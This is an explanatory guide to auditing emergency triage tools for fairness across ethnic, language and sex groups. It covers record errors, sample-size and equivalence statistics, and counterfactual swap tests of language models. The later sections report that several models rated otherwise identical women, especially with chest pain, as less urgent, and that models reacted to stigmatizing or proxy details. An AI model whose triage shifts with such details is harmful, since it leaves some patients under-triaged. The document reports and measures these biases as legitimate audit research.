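Clerks usually record race, ethnicity and language at registration. For new patients this often happens after triage, according to *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, and the entries can be incomplete. Dean and Ruddle (2026), in *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*, analysed 24.2 million emergency records from England and found no usable ethnicity in 14.9% of them. About half of those had a code meaning that the patient declined to answer, and most of the others had a code for patients who could not answer or were not asked.

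Ethnicity was missing for 19% of patients with minor conditions and 11% of those who needed very urgent care. It was missing for 17% of people who came once that year and 9% of those who came more than ten times. The site the patient attended was the strongest predictor of a missing entry. Among acute hospital trusts, the missing share ranged from 0.2% to 37%. A hospital near the top of that range could probably record ethnicity for many more patients by changing how its staff ask.

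Wrong entries are harder to notice than missing ones. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared the race recorded for 4,333 children in Michigan with the race their parents reported. Even after the researchers merged the detailed categories into five or six broad ones, 12% to 21% of records did not match, depending on the health system. In the worst system, parents described 265 children as Black. Staff had recorded 188 of them as Black, 38 as "other", 16 as white and one as American Indian or Pacific Islander, and had left 22 blank.

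*Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* reports that some of these errors arise because clerks guess a patient's race or ethnicity from their surname or appearance. It also describes a study of patients admitted to two different hospitals, in which White and Black patients usually had the same race on file at both, but patients in other categories often did not.

Language and disability records can be wrong or incomplete. A clerk may record a patient's language as English because his daughter answered the questions in English. Recording whether he needs an interpreter would be more useful to an auditor. Many hospitals have no standard question about disability, so auditors search the diagnosis codes. A code for hearing loss does not show whether the patient could understand the triage nurse, and someone who rarely sees a doctor may have no code at all.

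### Categories that merge different communities

The invented hospital's records put Haitian patients in the category "Black". Suppose Black patients have 180 critical cases a year, of which 36 are Haitian. If the tool flags 80% of the Haitian cases and 90% of the other 144, its sensitivity for Black patients is 88%. An auditor comparing that with 90% for non-Black patients would see little cause for concern.

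Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, split four broad racial categories in the Boston database, MIMIC-IV-ED, into 26 narrower groups and tested models that predicted hospital admission, critical illness and return visits. For 9 of 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance varied more within the broad categories than between them. Predictions for all three outcomes were significantly worse for Brazilian patients, whom the database counts as white, than for white patients overall. The admission model also missed a larger share of the patients who went on to be admitted among Brazilian patients than among white patients overall.

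Finer categories also have drawbacks. Many patients do not choose one, including 39% of the Asian patients in the Boston data. Freed and colleagues warn that longer lists create more opportunities for error, and one of their health systems offered 49 racial categories. Splitting a category leaves fewer critical cases in each part. A hospital can keep the list manageable by adding options only for nearby communities, and it can store them so that an auditor can combine them later.

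### Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses

When ethnicity is missing, researchers sometimes estimate it from a patient's surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. If Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the patient's neighbourhood, the odds change from 40:60 to 120:60, and the estimated chance that the patient is Black rises to 67%.

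Inferring race from names and addresses would not help much with the Haitian community, because the method normally produces census categories and would at best label its members Black. It also makes more mistakes about people whose name or address is unusual for their group, such as a woman who took her husband's surname or a Black family in a mostly white suburb. If the auditor assigns each patient the most likely category, the estimated "Black" group will come mostly from segregated neighbourhoods. A gap caused by living far from the hospital could then look like a racial gap. Weighting patients by their probability of belonging to each category reduces this problem but does not remove it.

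Any method based on neighbourhoods leaves out patients without an address on file. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, this left 5.6% of patients without a score on one index of neighbourhood disadvantage and 7.4% without a score on another.

More complex statistical methods do not reliably solve the problem of missing race and ethnicity data. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* compared four ways of filling in missing entries in the records of children with staphylococcal infections, using individual and neighbourhood data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did well at identifying Hispanic children, but simpler methods did as well or better for race. The children with missing entries also differed from the others, so accuracy measured on complete records may overstate how well a method works on incomplete ones. *Statistical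 Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* cautions that dropping incomplete records can also introduce bias, as can filling in the missing entries.

It is usually better to ask patients their ethnicity. Only critical cases count towards sensitivity, and the invented hospital has about 1,200 of them a year. If ethnicity is missing for 11%, as it was for very urgent patients in England, staff would need to contact about 130 patients or their families. Staff can also check a sample of existing entries. Freed and colleagues did this, and fewer than 5% of the parents they approached refused.

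### Patients who never reach the hospital

Emergency records leave out people who stayed away, went elsewhere or followed a symptom checker's advice to remain at home. Dean and Ruddle note that ethnic minorities in England are less likely to engage with health services. If only the sickest members of a community come to the hospital, their illness will often be obvious, and the tool may seem more sensitive for that community than it would if everyone came. A patient who waited six hours because of undertriage may also stay away the next time, so the data would miss any second error.

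The auditor can start by comparing a community's share of visits with its share of the local population. If Haitian residents make up 6% of the population but 3% of visits, the reason may be innocent. For example, they may be younger and need less emergency care. If the difference persists within age bands, the auditor may be able to learn what happens to the people who do not come from ambulance records, death registrations and local organisations.

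### How missing data can hide or create a gap

Suppose the invented hospital's tool flags 29 of the community's 36 critical patients (81%) and 90% of critical patients from other groups. Some of the seven missed patients deteriorate in the waiting room and go straight to intensive care before a clerk finishes registering them. If ethnicity is missing for four of these seven and for two of the 29 flagged patients, the audit counts 27 of 30 patients as flagged, or 90%, and shows no gap.

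Missing data can also make a gap appear where none exists. Suppose the tool flags 32 of the 36 (89%), but 14 of those 32 arrive unconscious and cannot give their ethnicity. Unconscious patients are easy for the tool to flag, so the audit loses its easiest cases and counts only 18 flagged out of 22, or 82%. The hospital's long-standing patients already have their ethnicity on file, so the comparison group loses few cases and the tool's measured sensitivity for that group stays near 90%.

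Errors in recorded race or ethnicity usually make the measured gap smaller than the real one. In one of the Michigan health systems, parents confirmed only 67 of the 99 children whom staff had recorded as Hispanic, although 13 of the other 32 left the question blank. A triage tool might have 90% sensitivity for one group and 80% for another. If a third of the patients recorded in the second group actually belong to the first, the second group's measured sensitivity is about 83%, and the 10-point gap appears to be about 7 points.

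Missing clinical information causes a different problem, because it affects the tool itself. *Potential source of bias in AI models* describes the common practice of assuming a normal result for any test that nobody ordered. If physicians test one group less often, a model developed this way will underestimate how ill that group is. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, summarises a study of children with asthma in which data were missing for 41% of poorer children and 24% of better-off ones. The model's error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter as for the others.

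The only direct test with a triage model found a smaller effect. In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, Teeple, Smith and colleagues studied TriageGO, a risk score with nearly the same inputs as the one Levin and colleagues describe. If an illness is missing from a patient's problem list, the model treats the patient as not having it. The researchers reran the model on visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital using the problem list as it stood at the end of each visit. AUC rose by 0.027 to 0.058, and the increase was about the same for Black and white patients. Other measures changed slightly more for white patients.

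So missing history made the tool less accurate without creating much of a racial gap, at least in this hospital. But the "complete" lists may have been less complete for Black patients. At triage, about 36% of each group had an empty list. By discharge, the share had fallen to 20.4% of white patients and 24.1% of Black patients. If staff were slower to record Black patients' illnesses, the experiment understates how much the missing data affected them.

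### How many critical cases an audit needs

Even perfect records leave the auditor with 36 critical cases a year. The usual approximate formula for the uncertainty in a sensitivity *p* measured on *n* critical cases is:

95% interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a sample of 36 and a sensitivity of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 36), or about 13 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 93%. This formula is rough for samples this small. Wilson's interval is more reliable, and runs from 65% to 90% if the tool flags 29 of the 36. Repeat visits add more uncertainty, because two visits by the same person give less information than visits by two people.

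The hospital's other patients have about 1,164 critical cases a year, so the auditor can treat their sensitivity of 90% as known. To find out how many cases the community needs, the auditor chooses the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm:

*n* = (1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

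Here *p*₀ is the known sensitivity of 90% and *p*₁ is the 80% that the auditor wants to be able to detect. The result is (1.96 × 0.30 + 0.84 × 0.40)² ÷ 0.10², or about 85 critical cases, which the hospital needs 2.4 years to collect. If the comparison group were equally small, its sensitivity would be uncertain too, and each group would need about 200 cases.

The same formula can be solved for the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true gap that an audit of a given size would probably find.

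| Critical cases | Years at this hospital | 95% interval around 80% | Minimum detectable effect, compared with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | ±13 points | 16 points |
| 85 | 2.4 | ±9 points | 10 points |
| 180 | 5 | ±6 points | 7 points |
| 316 | 8.8 | ±4 points | 5 points |

A hospital that adopts a 5-point tolerance for this community would therefore need almost nine years of data to check whether the gap stays within it. Roy and colleagues calculate each group's detectable gap from its positive cases because the number of critical patients matters much more than the total number of patients.

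Developers have the same difficulty when they train a model. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses the example of a kidney injury model, for which a standard calculation gives a minimum sample size of 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 370 white patients, 18 Hispanic patients and 13 Asian patients. A model trained on that sample could still give unreliable predictions for the smaller groups.

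### Pooling years or hospitals

If the invented hospital waits 2.4 years for 85 cases, the developer may have replaced the model by then. If the model produces a risk score, the auditor can instead run the current version on several years of old records, as long as they contain the inputs it needs. This takes little work, but the community, its interpreters and the hospital's admission practices may all have changed over those years. The auditor should look at each year separately before combining them.

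Three similar hospitals would have 108 of the community's critical cases in one year, enough to detect a gap of about 9 points. Each hospital can count its own flagged and missed patients and share only the totals, which makes it easier to comply with legal limits on ethnicity data. The hospitals must first agree on what counts as critical and who counts as Haitian. They must also use the same version of the triage tool and the same threshold.

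A combined result can mislead every hospital that contributed to it. Suppose three hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients from the community, and the tool's sensitivity for them is 90% at two hospitals and 60% at the third. The pooled figure is 80%, and relying on it would lead the first two hospitals to look for a problem they do not have and the third to underestimate its own.

### Borrowing strength with a hierarchical model

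A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling everything and treating each hospital alone. It estimates all the hospitals together and moves each local result towards the average, with the largest adjustments where data are scarcest. In a simple version:

Adjusted estimate = *w* × local result + (1 − *w*) × average of all hospitals

*w* = variance between hospitals ÷ (variance between hospitals + sampling variance of the local result)

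Suppose the tool's average sensitivity for Haitian patients across many hospitals is 88%, and true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 points. The hypothetical hospital's own result is 80%, with a standard error of 6.7 points. The weight on that result, *w*, is 4² ÷ (4² + 6.7²), or about 0.26, so the adjusted estimate is 86%. Its 95% interval is about 7 points either way, half as wide as the interval from the hospital's data alone.

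That precision depends on assuming that this hospital resembles the others. If it has no Haitian Creole interpreters and the others do, its low result may be correct, in which case the adjustment has removed most of a real gap. The estimate also depends on how much hospitals differ, which is hard to measure with only a few. If the standard deviation between hospitals were 10 points, the adjusted figure would be 82%. The auditor should publish the local result beside the adjusted one, explain which hospitals the model included, and show how the adjusted result changes under other reasonable assumptions.

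### Reviewing cases when the numbers are too small

At 80% sensitivity, the tool misses about seven critical Haitian patients a year, so clinicians can review every case, as in a small hospital. They should also read the records of missed patients from other groups with similar complaints, to avoid blaming the patients' background for errors that affect every group. For example, reviewers might find that the triage software had no suitable entry for a phrase Haitian patients often use for chest pain, so nurses had chosen "other complaint" in four of the seven cases. The hospital could correct that without waiting for 85 cases.

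*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends switching to case review for groups too small for a statistical verdict. The auditor should examine how the tool reaches its decisions, which inputs it uses, how group membership could affect them, and what staff do in practice. The main drawbacks are the demand on clinicians' time and the risk of judging with hindsight. Case review also gives no error rate, so it cannot show whether a tolerance has been met.

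### Many comparisons and intersecting groups

An audit that runs 20 independent tests, one per group, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the tool treats every group equally well. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group must then meet a threshold of 0.25%, so telling a rate of 80% apart from 90% requires about 155 critical cases instead of 85. The Haitian community would take 4.3 years to reach that number.

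After Movva and colleagues applied this correction, the admission model's false-negative rate still differed significantly between the narrower groups within all four broad racial categories. For critical illness, the rate differed significantly only within the white category. The tests for critical illness had far less power, because about 45% of visits ended in admission and only 6% in a critical outcome. Korean patients, for example, made 774 visits, which would include about 46 critical cases at the average rate. The tool may therefore have missed critically ill patients at different rates across the narrower Asian, Black and Hispanic groups without the tests detecting it.

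A strict correction for multiple comparisons suits research better than patient safety, because in triage a missed gap can do more harm than an unnecessary investigation. A sensible plan is to name a few main comparisons in advance, correct for those, and treat any other apparent gap as a reason to look further. Other methods, such as Benjamini and Hochberg's, limit the share of false alarms among the gaps an audit reports, and reduce statistical power less than a strict correction does. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends reporting both the power and the correction beside each result.

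The number of comparisons rises quickly when patients belong to more than one group of interest. A tool might flag 90% of critical cases among Haitian men and 70% among Haitian women, but 70% among other men and 90% among other women. If the four groups had equal numbers of critical cases, the tool's sensitivity would be 80% for men, women, Haitian patients and other patients. Researchers call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, and an auditor can find it only by testing the combinations.

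Lett and colleagues trained admission models for two Boston emergency departments and measured the effect of accounting for combinations of race and gender. In the adult department, the average false-negative rate across these combined groups was 14.2% without fairness adjustment. It fell to 13.2% when the researchers adjusted for race and gender separately, and to 12.5% when they adjusted for the combinations. The extra gain was small, but adjusting for the combinations did not reduce overall accuracy.

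The researchers ignored groups with less than 0.1% of the sample to avoid fitting their calibration adjustment to noise. The children's hospital had 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, or 0.13% of the total. Dividing these visits by gender puts at least one of the two groups below the 0.1% limit.

In the invented hospital, Haitian women over 65 might have eight critical cases a year. The 95% interval around a sensitivity of 80% would then be 28 points either way, and the hospital would need more than ten years to collect 85 cases. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any gap, however large, to be statistically significant. If a group has only two critical patients, a tool with 90% sensitivity would miss both by chance 1% of the time. That is above the corrected threshold of 0.25%, so missing both would not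 count as significant, but an auditor can still read the two records.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show fairness

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no gap. Data from only a few patients seldom do, even when a gap exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* shows this by building the same 15-point gap into simulated groups of different sizes. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and 95% when it had 120. Because the gap was present in every run, an auditor who reported "no significant difference" for the smallest groups would always have been wrong.

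Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption by presuming that the gap is larger than the tolerance until the data show otherwise. The auditor calculates a 90% interval for the gap and declares equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% risk of error. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* proposes this approach for medical models and adds a power calculation.

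The table applies both tests to four possible results, with a tolerance of 5 points either side of the known 90%.

| Critical patients flagged | Sensitivity and 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 of 36 | 92% (84% to 99%) | No significant difference | Not shown | Unresolved |
| 277 of 308 | 90% (87% to 93%) | No significant difference | Shown | Within the tolerance |
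| 880 of 1,000 | 88% (86% to 90%) | Significant difference | Shown | A real gap, but within the tolerance |
| 92 of 120 | 77% (70% to 83%) | Significant difference | Not shown | Gap larger than the tolerance |

In the first row, the tool seems to do slightly better for the Haitian community than for other patients, but the data are also consistent with it doing 6 points worse for the community. If the tool is equally sensitive for both groups, the hospital needs about 308 critical cases for an 80% chance of showing that the two sensitivities are within 5 points of each other. Collecting that many would take 8.6 years. With a tolerance of 10 points, the hospital needs 77 cases. Showing only that the tool is no more than 5 points worse for the community takes about 223.

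Published audits often skip this step. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) describes differences by first language as small. Sensitivity differed by 1 point between people whose first language was English and those with another first language, but the 95% interval ran from 13 points in one direction to 11 in the other. The data are compatible with equal performance and with a gap that most hospitals would consider unacceptable.

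*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of its own software for approving insurance claims, compares each confidence interval with a tolerance and calls a result inconclusive if the test had less than 80% power. A triage audit could adopt the same rule, provided that the hospital acts on inconclusive results. It might collect more data, start a case review, or let the tool raise but not lower the urgency of patients in the affected group until more is known.

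### Why results from another city may not transfer

The hypothetical hospital's supplier might offer results from Miami, where the tool flagged 92% of 400 critically ill Haitian patients. The 95% interval is less than 3 points either way, far narrower than the hospital could produce itself, but it covers only uncertainty about the tool's performance in Miami. Studies often lack evidence from more than one place. Razzano reviewed 17 studies of AI that identifies social risks such as poverty or unstable housing, and found that few had tested their models on outside data.

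Zhu and colleagues show how much results can differ between sites. They compared language models' ratings of interviews from 19 sites with those of trained researchers. At 58% of sites, the best model's sensitivity differed by more than 10 points from its sensitivity at Melbourne, the largest site. In Hartford it was 38 points lower than in Melbourne (interval 11 to 66 points lower). Some of the other differences could be chance. At Temple, sensitivity was 32 points lower, but the interval ran from 85 points lower to 22 points higher. All the sites used the same structured interview in English, so results could vary even more for triage notes, which different departments write in different ways. The researchers at each site may also have rated symptoms differently, in which case some of the variation comes from the reference standard.

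The Miami result could be wrong for the invented hospital. Miami's Haitian patients may be older and more often have a diagnosed heart condition, which makes a heart attack easier for the tool to recognise. They may also describe their symptoms directly to a nurse who speaks Haitian Creole, while patients at the other hospital rely on a relative or a telephone interpreter. The same model will perform worse if it receives "feels unwell" instead of "crushing chest pain".

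Triage tools depend on vital signs, so the equipment that measures them can affect the results. Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which pulse oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In these cases, the oximeter showed at least 92% when the true level was below 88%. These patients would not trigger the ESI check for readings below 92%. Hospitals using the same software could therefore have different racial gaps if their oximeters differ.

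Institutions also code race and ethnicity differently. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) describes an attempt to combine records from 56 US institutions that used ten different schemes. Miami's "Haitian" group might include everyone born in Haiti, while the invented hospital counts people who prefer Haitian Creole and misses their English-speaking children. Practices can differ even within one city. Of Lett and colleagues' two Boston hospitals, the children's hospital kept race and Hispanic ethnicity in separate fields, while the adult database combined them.

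The hospital can check much of this before it has enough critical cases to measure sensitivity. It can use all 1,800 of the community's visits to measure how often pain scores are missing, how often nurses choose "other complaint", and how many patients have an empty problem list. With that many visits, each percentage is uncertain by at most about 2 points. If 30% of Haitian patients are recorded under "other complaint" at this hospital and 8% are in Miami, the auditor has good reason to distrust the supplier's 92% and to start the case review with those patients.

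## Testing language models by changing patient details

The hospital in the previous section had only 36 critically ill Haitian patients a year. If its triage tool is a language model, the auditor can also run it on altered records, which costs little. The auditor can take a thousand past cases, describe each patient as Haitian, and count how many of the recommended triage levels change. This is a counterfactual test, in which the auditor runs the same case twice with one patient detail changed and compares the outputs. The flip rate is the share of these pairs in which the assigned urgency changes.

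### The test step by step

1. The auditor draws real cases from local records, covering every triage level and the common complaints, and deletes anything that gives away the answer, such as the nurse's level.
2. Clinicians take out cases in which the new detail would be impossible or ought to change the urgency.
3. The auditor changes one detail and keeps everything else word for word. To change a patient's sex, for example, the auditor replaces "male" with "female" and corrects the pronouns.
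4. The model rates both versions, with the prompt and settings that the hospital will use.
5. The auditor also runs unaltered cases more than once, to learn how often the model changes its answer for no reason.
6. The auditor reports the flip rate beside that random variation, and counts separately the flips that made each group less urgent.
7. The auditor adds a dangerous finding, such as a seizure, to some of the cases. A model that ignored all new information would have a flip rate of zero and be useless.

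Test cases can give away the answer in ways that are easy to miss. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, first tried cases that stated the patient's own pain rating. Two of their four models repeated that number every time, which would have hidden any bias, so the researchers removed the rating.

Clinicians' review of the cases is just as important, because changing a patient's sex or age can change how urgent the case is. *EQUITRIAGE*, which swapped patients' sex, left 22 of its 9,368 cases unpaired because they involved pregnancy, ovaries, testicles, the prostate or the cervix, but sex can affect urgency in other cases too. Lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman may mean an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill her, so a model that rates her as more urgent than an otherwise identical man is correct. A swap may also produce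 a man who takes the contraceptive pill. Age is even harder to swap, because a pulse of 140 is normal in a newborn but alarming in an adult.

### Separating bias from random variation

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same case can get level 2 in one run and level 3 in the next. Bellibatlu (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical model ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, a rate researchers call the noise floor. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for warnings about controlled drugs. Setting the model to always choose the most likely word lowers the floor but does not reliably remove it.

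An obvious rule would be to suspect bias only if the flip rate exceeds the noise floor. Bellibatlu shows why this rule fails. Suppose a model rates a man as urgent in 90% of runs and an otherwise identical woman as urgent in 80%. If the auditor runs the man's case twice, the answers differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). For the woman's case they differ 32% of the time, so the average noise floor is 25%. If the auditor compares the man with the woman, the answers differ 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). For any yes-or-no output:

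Flip rate = noise floor + (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the chances that the model rates each version as urgent. A 10-point disadvantage for women raises the flip rate by only 1 point, which an auditor could easily overlook.

Counting the direction of the flips reveals it. In 18% of pairs the model rates only the man as urgent, and in 8% only the woman. Random variation alone would split the flips about evenly. With *b* flips against women and *c* against men, a simple test is:

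*z* = (*b* − *c*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*)

A *z* above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. In the example, 1,000 pairs would include 180 flips against women and 80 against men, so *z* is about 6.

### Swapping sex in 9,346 Boston cases

*EQUITRIAGE* (May 2026) is the most detailed published test of this kind for triage. The researchers built short case summaries from MIMIC-IV-ED, the Boston database, with roughly equal numbers at each triage level and for each of eight kinds of complaint. The database contains no names, so they invented names typical of each patient's sex and race. For 9,346 cases, they made a second version with the patient's sex switched and a new name. Five models rated every version under four prompts, producing 374,275 valid answers.

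The table shows the flip rate with an ordinary prompt, and how many times the model rated the woman less urgent for each time it rated the man less urgent. The last two columns give the flip rate when the researchers hid the patient's name, age and sex, and when they asked the model to reason step by step.

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women per flip against men (95% interval) | Flip rate, details hidden | Flip rate, step by step |
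|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | 4.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | 11.9% | 57.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | 13.5% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | 63.5% | 63.9% |

DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man as less urgent in about 3.8%. Gemini showed a weaker bias in the same direction. Nemotron showed a slight bias against men, and the other two models showed no clear bias in either direction.

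The disadvantage for women was greatest in chest pain cases, where it is most dangerous. Among DeepSeek's chest pain cases, 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.8 to 1. Gemini's results for women also worsened with age, with the ratio rising from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over. In hospital care for heart attacks, younger women fare worst compared with men of the same age, so an auditor who expected models to copy human care might not have checked the results for older women.

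The researchers conclude that all five models respond systematically to a patient's sex, because every flip rate exceeded the 5% they had allowed in advance for random variation. Their results cast doubt on this. When they hid the name, age and sex, the two versions of each case should have been identical, so any remaining flips were noise. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron flipped about as often as before, or more often. These rates suggest that most of the three models' original flips had nothing to do with sex, although they are only a rough guide to the noise with an ordinary prompt, because hiding a patient's age may make a model less certain. The researchers measured noise directly only for Gemini, by running 500 cases twice, and found 2 changes in 499 valid pairs (0.4%).

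The direction of the flips is stronger evidence of bias, because noise does not favour either sex. In a follow-up test, the researchers gave DeepSeek a different name of the same sex and race, such as Aaliyah instead of Keisha. It changed its answer in 9.9% of cases, and the changes did not favour either direction. When the researchers changed only the words for sex, the flip rate was similar, at 11.0%, but flips went against women 1.57 times as often as against men. Auditors can use a name change that keeps sex and race the same as a second control.

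For Gemini, the disadvantage for women appeared only when the researchers changed both the name and the sex. However, they ran Gemini's follow-up tests through a different hosting company from the main test, and the flip rate in every follow-up was 18% or 19%, up from 11.7% in the main test. The change of host may explain part of the increase, so a hospital should test the exact version and hosting service it plans to use.

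### Hidden details, fairness instructions and step-by-step prompts

Hiding name, age and sex worked well for Gemini, whose flip rate fell to the level of noise while its agreement with the nurses hardly changed. Nemotron's agreement with the nurses fell by about half. For DeepSeek, the ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 2.15 to 1.00, but this would have happened with any model, because the two versions were identical once those details were hidden.

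In a follow-up test, the researchers hid only the name and sex. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, and they attributed the remaining disadvantage to age. The result does not support that conclusion, because the follow-up compared each shortened case with its original, while the main test compared two shortened versions with each other.

Telling a model to ignore demographics had mixed effects. The instruction reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without affecting accuracy. But Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3%, and GPT-4.1-Nano's rose from 9.9% to 38.1%.

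Prompting the models to reason step by step about the complaint, the vital signs and the likely resources before choosing a level gave worse results. Agreement with nurses fell for all five models, apparently because they treated each risk factor they listed as another reason for urgency. Flip rates rose for four models. Gemini's stayed the same only because it put 93% of patients at level 1, which leaves little room for flips. The researchers tried only one such prompt, on models without built-in reasoning, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

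Even with the ordinary prompt, the models matched the nurse's triage level in only 35% to 44% of cases. Gemini assigned level 2 to 78% of the patients whom nurses had placed at level 1. These errors affect women and men alike, so a swap test does not detect them.

### Good calibration with a bias against women

DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women, yet it passed the calibration check. Among patients it placed at the same triage level, the shares of women and men admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At level 3, for example, 43% of women and 43% of men were admitted.

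Both results can be true because a modest bias moves too few patients to change the admission rates much. Suppose a model correctly places 400 women at level 3, and 43% of them (172) need admission. It also wrongly moves 44 women down from level 2, half of whom need admission. The admission rate at level 3 rises only to 194 out of 444, or 43.7%. An auditor who checked only calibration would see a difference of less than 1 percentage point, even though the model had wrongly moved 22 women who needed admission to a less urgent level.

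### A swap test in Bordeaux

*EQUITRIAGE* summarises an earlier study by Guerra-Adames and colleagues, who used more than 150,000 admissions to the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital. The same case received a less urgent level about 2.1% more often when it described a woman. *EQUITRIAGE* describes its own effect as much larger, but it compares this percentage with a ratio. On a similar scale, the share of pairs in which DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent was 4.4 percentage points higher than the share in which it rated the man as less urgent. For Gemini, the difference was 1.7 points. If the French figure is also in percentage points, it falls between the two.

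Researchers can use the same method to study nurses. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes how to train a model to imitate nurses' past decisions and then swap the patient's sex. A consistent shift in the model's decisions suggests that the nurses treated women and men differently. But the model may also have biases from earlier training, so a hospital should not assume that it imitates its staff perfectly.

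### Frequent visitors, psychiatric history and stigmatizing language

An ordinary swap test does not show which of two answers was right, so Philip Jarrett and colleagues checked the answers against what later happened to the patients. They took records from Stanford Medicine and from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV-ED, and paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they asked three open-source models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. With neutral records, all three chose the right patient well over half the time.

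The team then added one detail to the record of the patient who later got worse. They counted a switch as harmful if a model had originally chosen that patient but now chose the other one. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that the team tested 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect, although results varied considerably between models.

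These effects are large for a single phrase, and they affect people whom emergency staff already tend to take less seriously. They do not prove that a model should ignore previous visits, because even a useful predictor will sometimes mislead, and a test that counts only harmful switches will find only those cases. An auditor should also add the detail to the records of patients who stayed well and count how often it corrects the model's choice.

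Stigmatizing language describes a patient in a way that invites blame or disbelief. In Jarrett's study, stigmatizing wording did more harm than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some pairs differed in clinical facts as well as tone. One compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin that day has a higher risk of overdose and serious infection, so a clinician might reasonably worry more about that patient, and it is hard to see why a model should rate the risk as lower.

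A hospital can search its own notes for stigmatizing language before it buys a tool. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* tested language models on this task, using sentences that contained preselected keywords. Staff should also read a sample of notes, because neutral words can express disbelief too, as in "patient claims the pain is 10 out of 10".

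### Hidden proxies for race and poverty

A proxy is a detail, such as arrival by ambulance, that carries information about a patient's group without naming it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) reports that white patients in the Boston records were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same triage level. GPT-4o-mini, the model Zhang tested, treated ambulance arrival as a sign of severity.

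Suppose a model rates 20% of patients who arrive by ambulance one level more urgent than it would if they had arrived another way, and 40% of white patients but only 25% of equally ill Black patients arrive by ambulance. The model then raises the urgency of 8% of the white patients and 5% of the Black patients. A test that changes only race would miss this disparity, because it doesn't change how the patient arrived.

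Zhang added 32 such details to 220 visits, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. For about three-quarters of the details, the model assigned a different average urgency to the two versions. Some details moved the urgency level in the same direction in both versions, which suggests that the model was reacting to the topic rather than to whether the detail was favourable.

The study is small, and some of its phrases contain medical information. The unfavourable version for employment mentions "frequent fatigue", which is a symptom. The one for ambulance arrival mentions a delay in finding transport, which can make an illness more dangerous. A change in a model's answer in response to these phrases may be medically justified.

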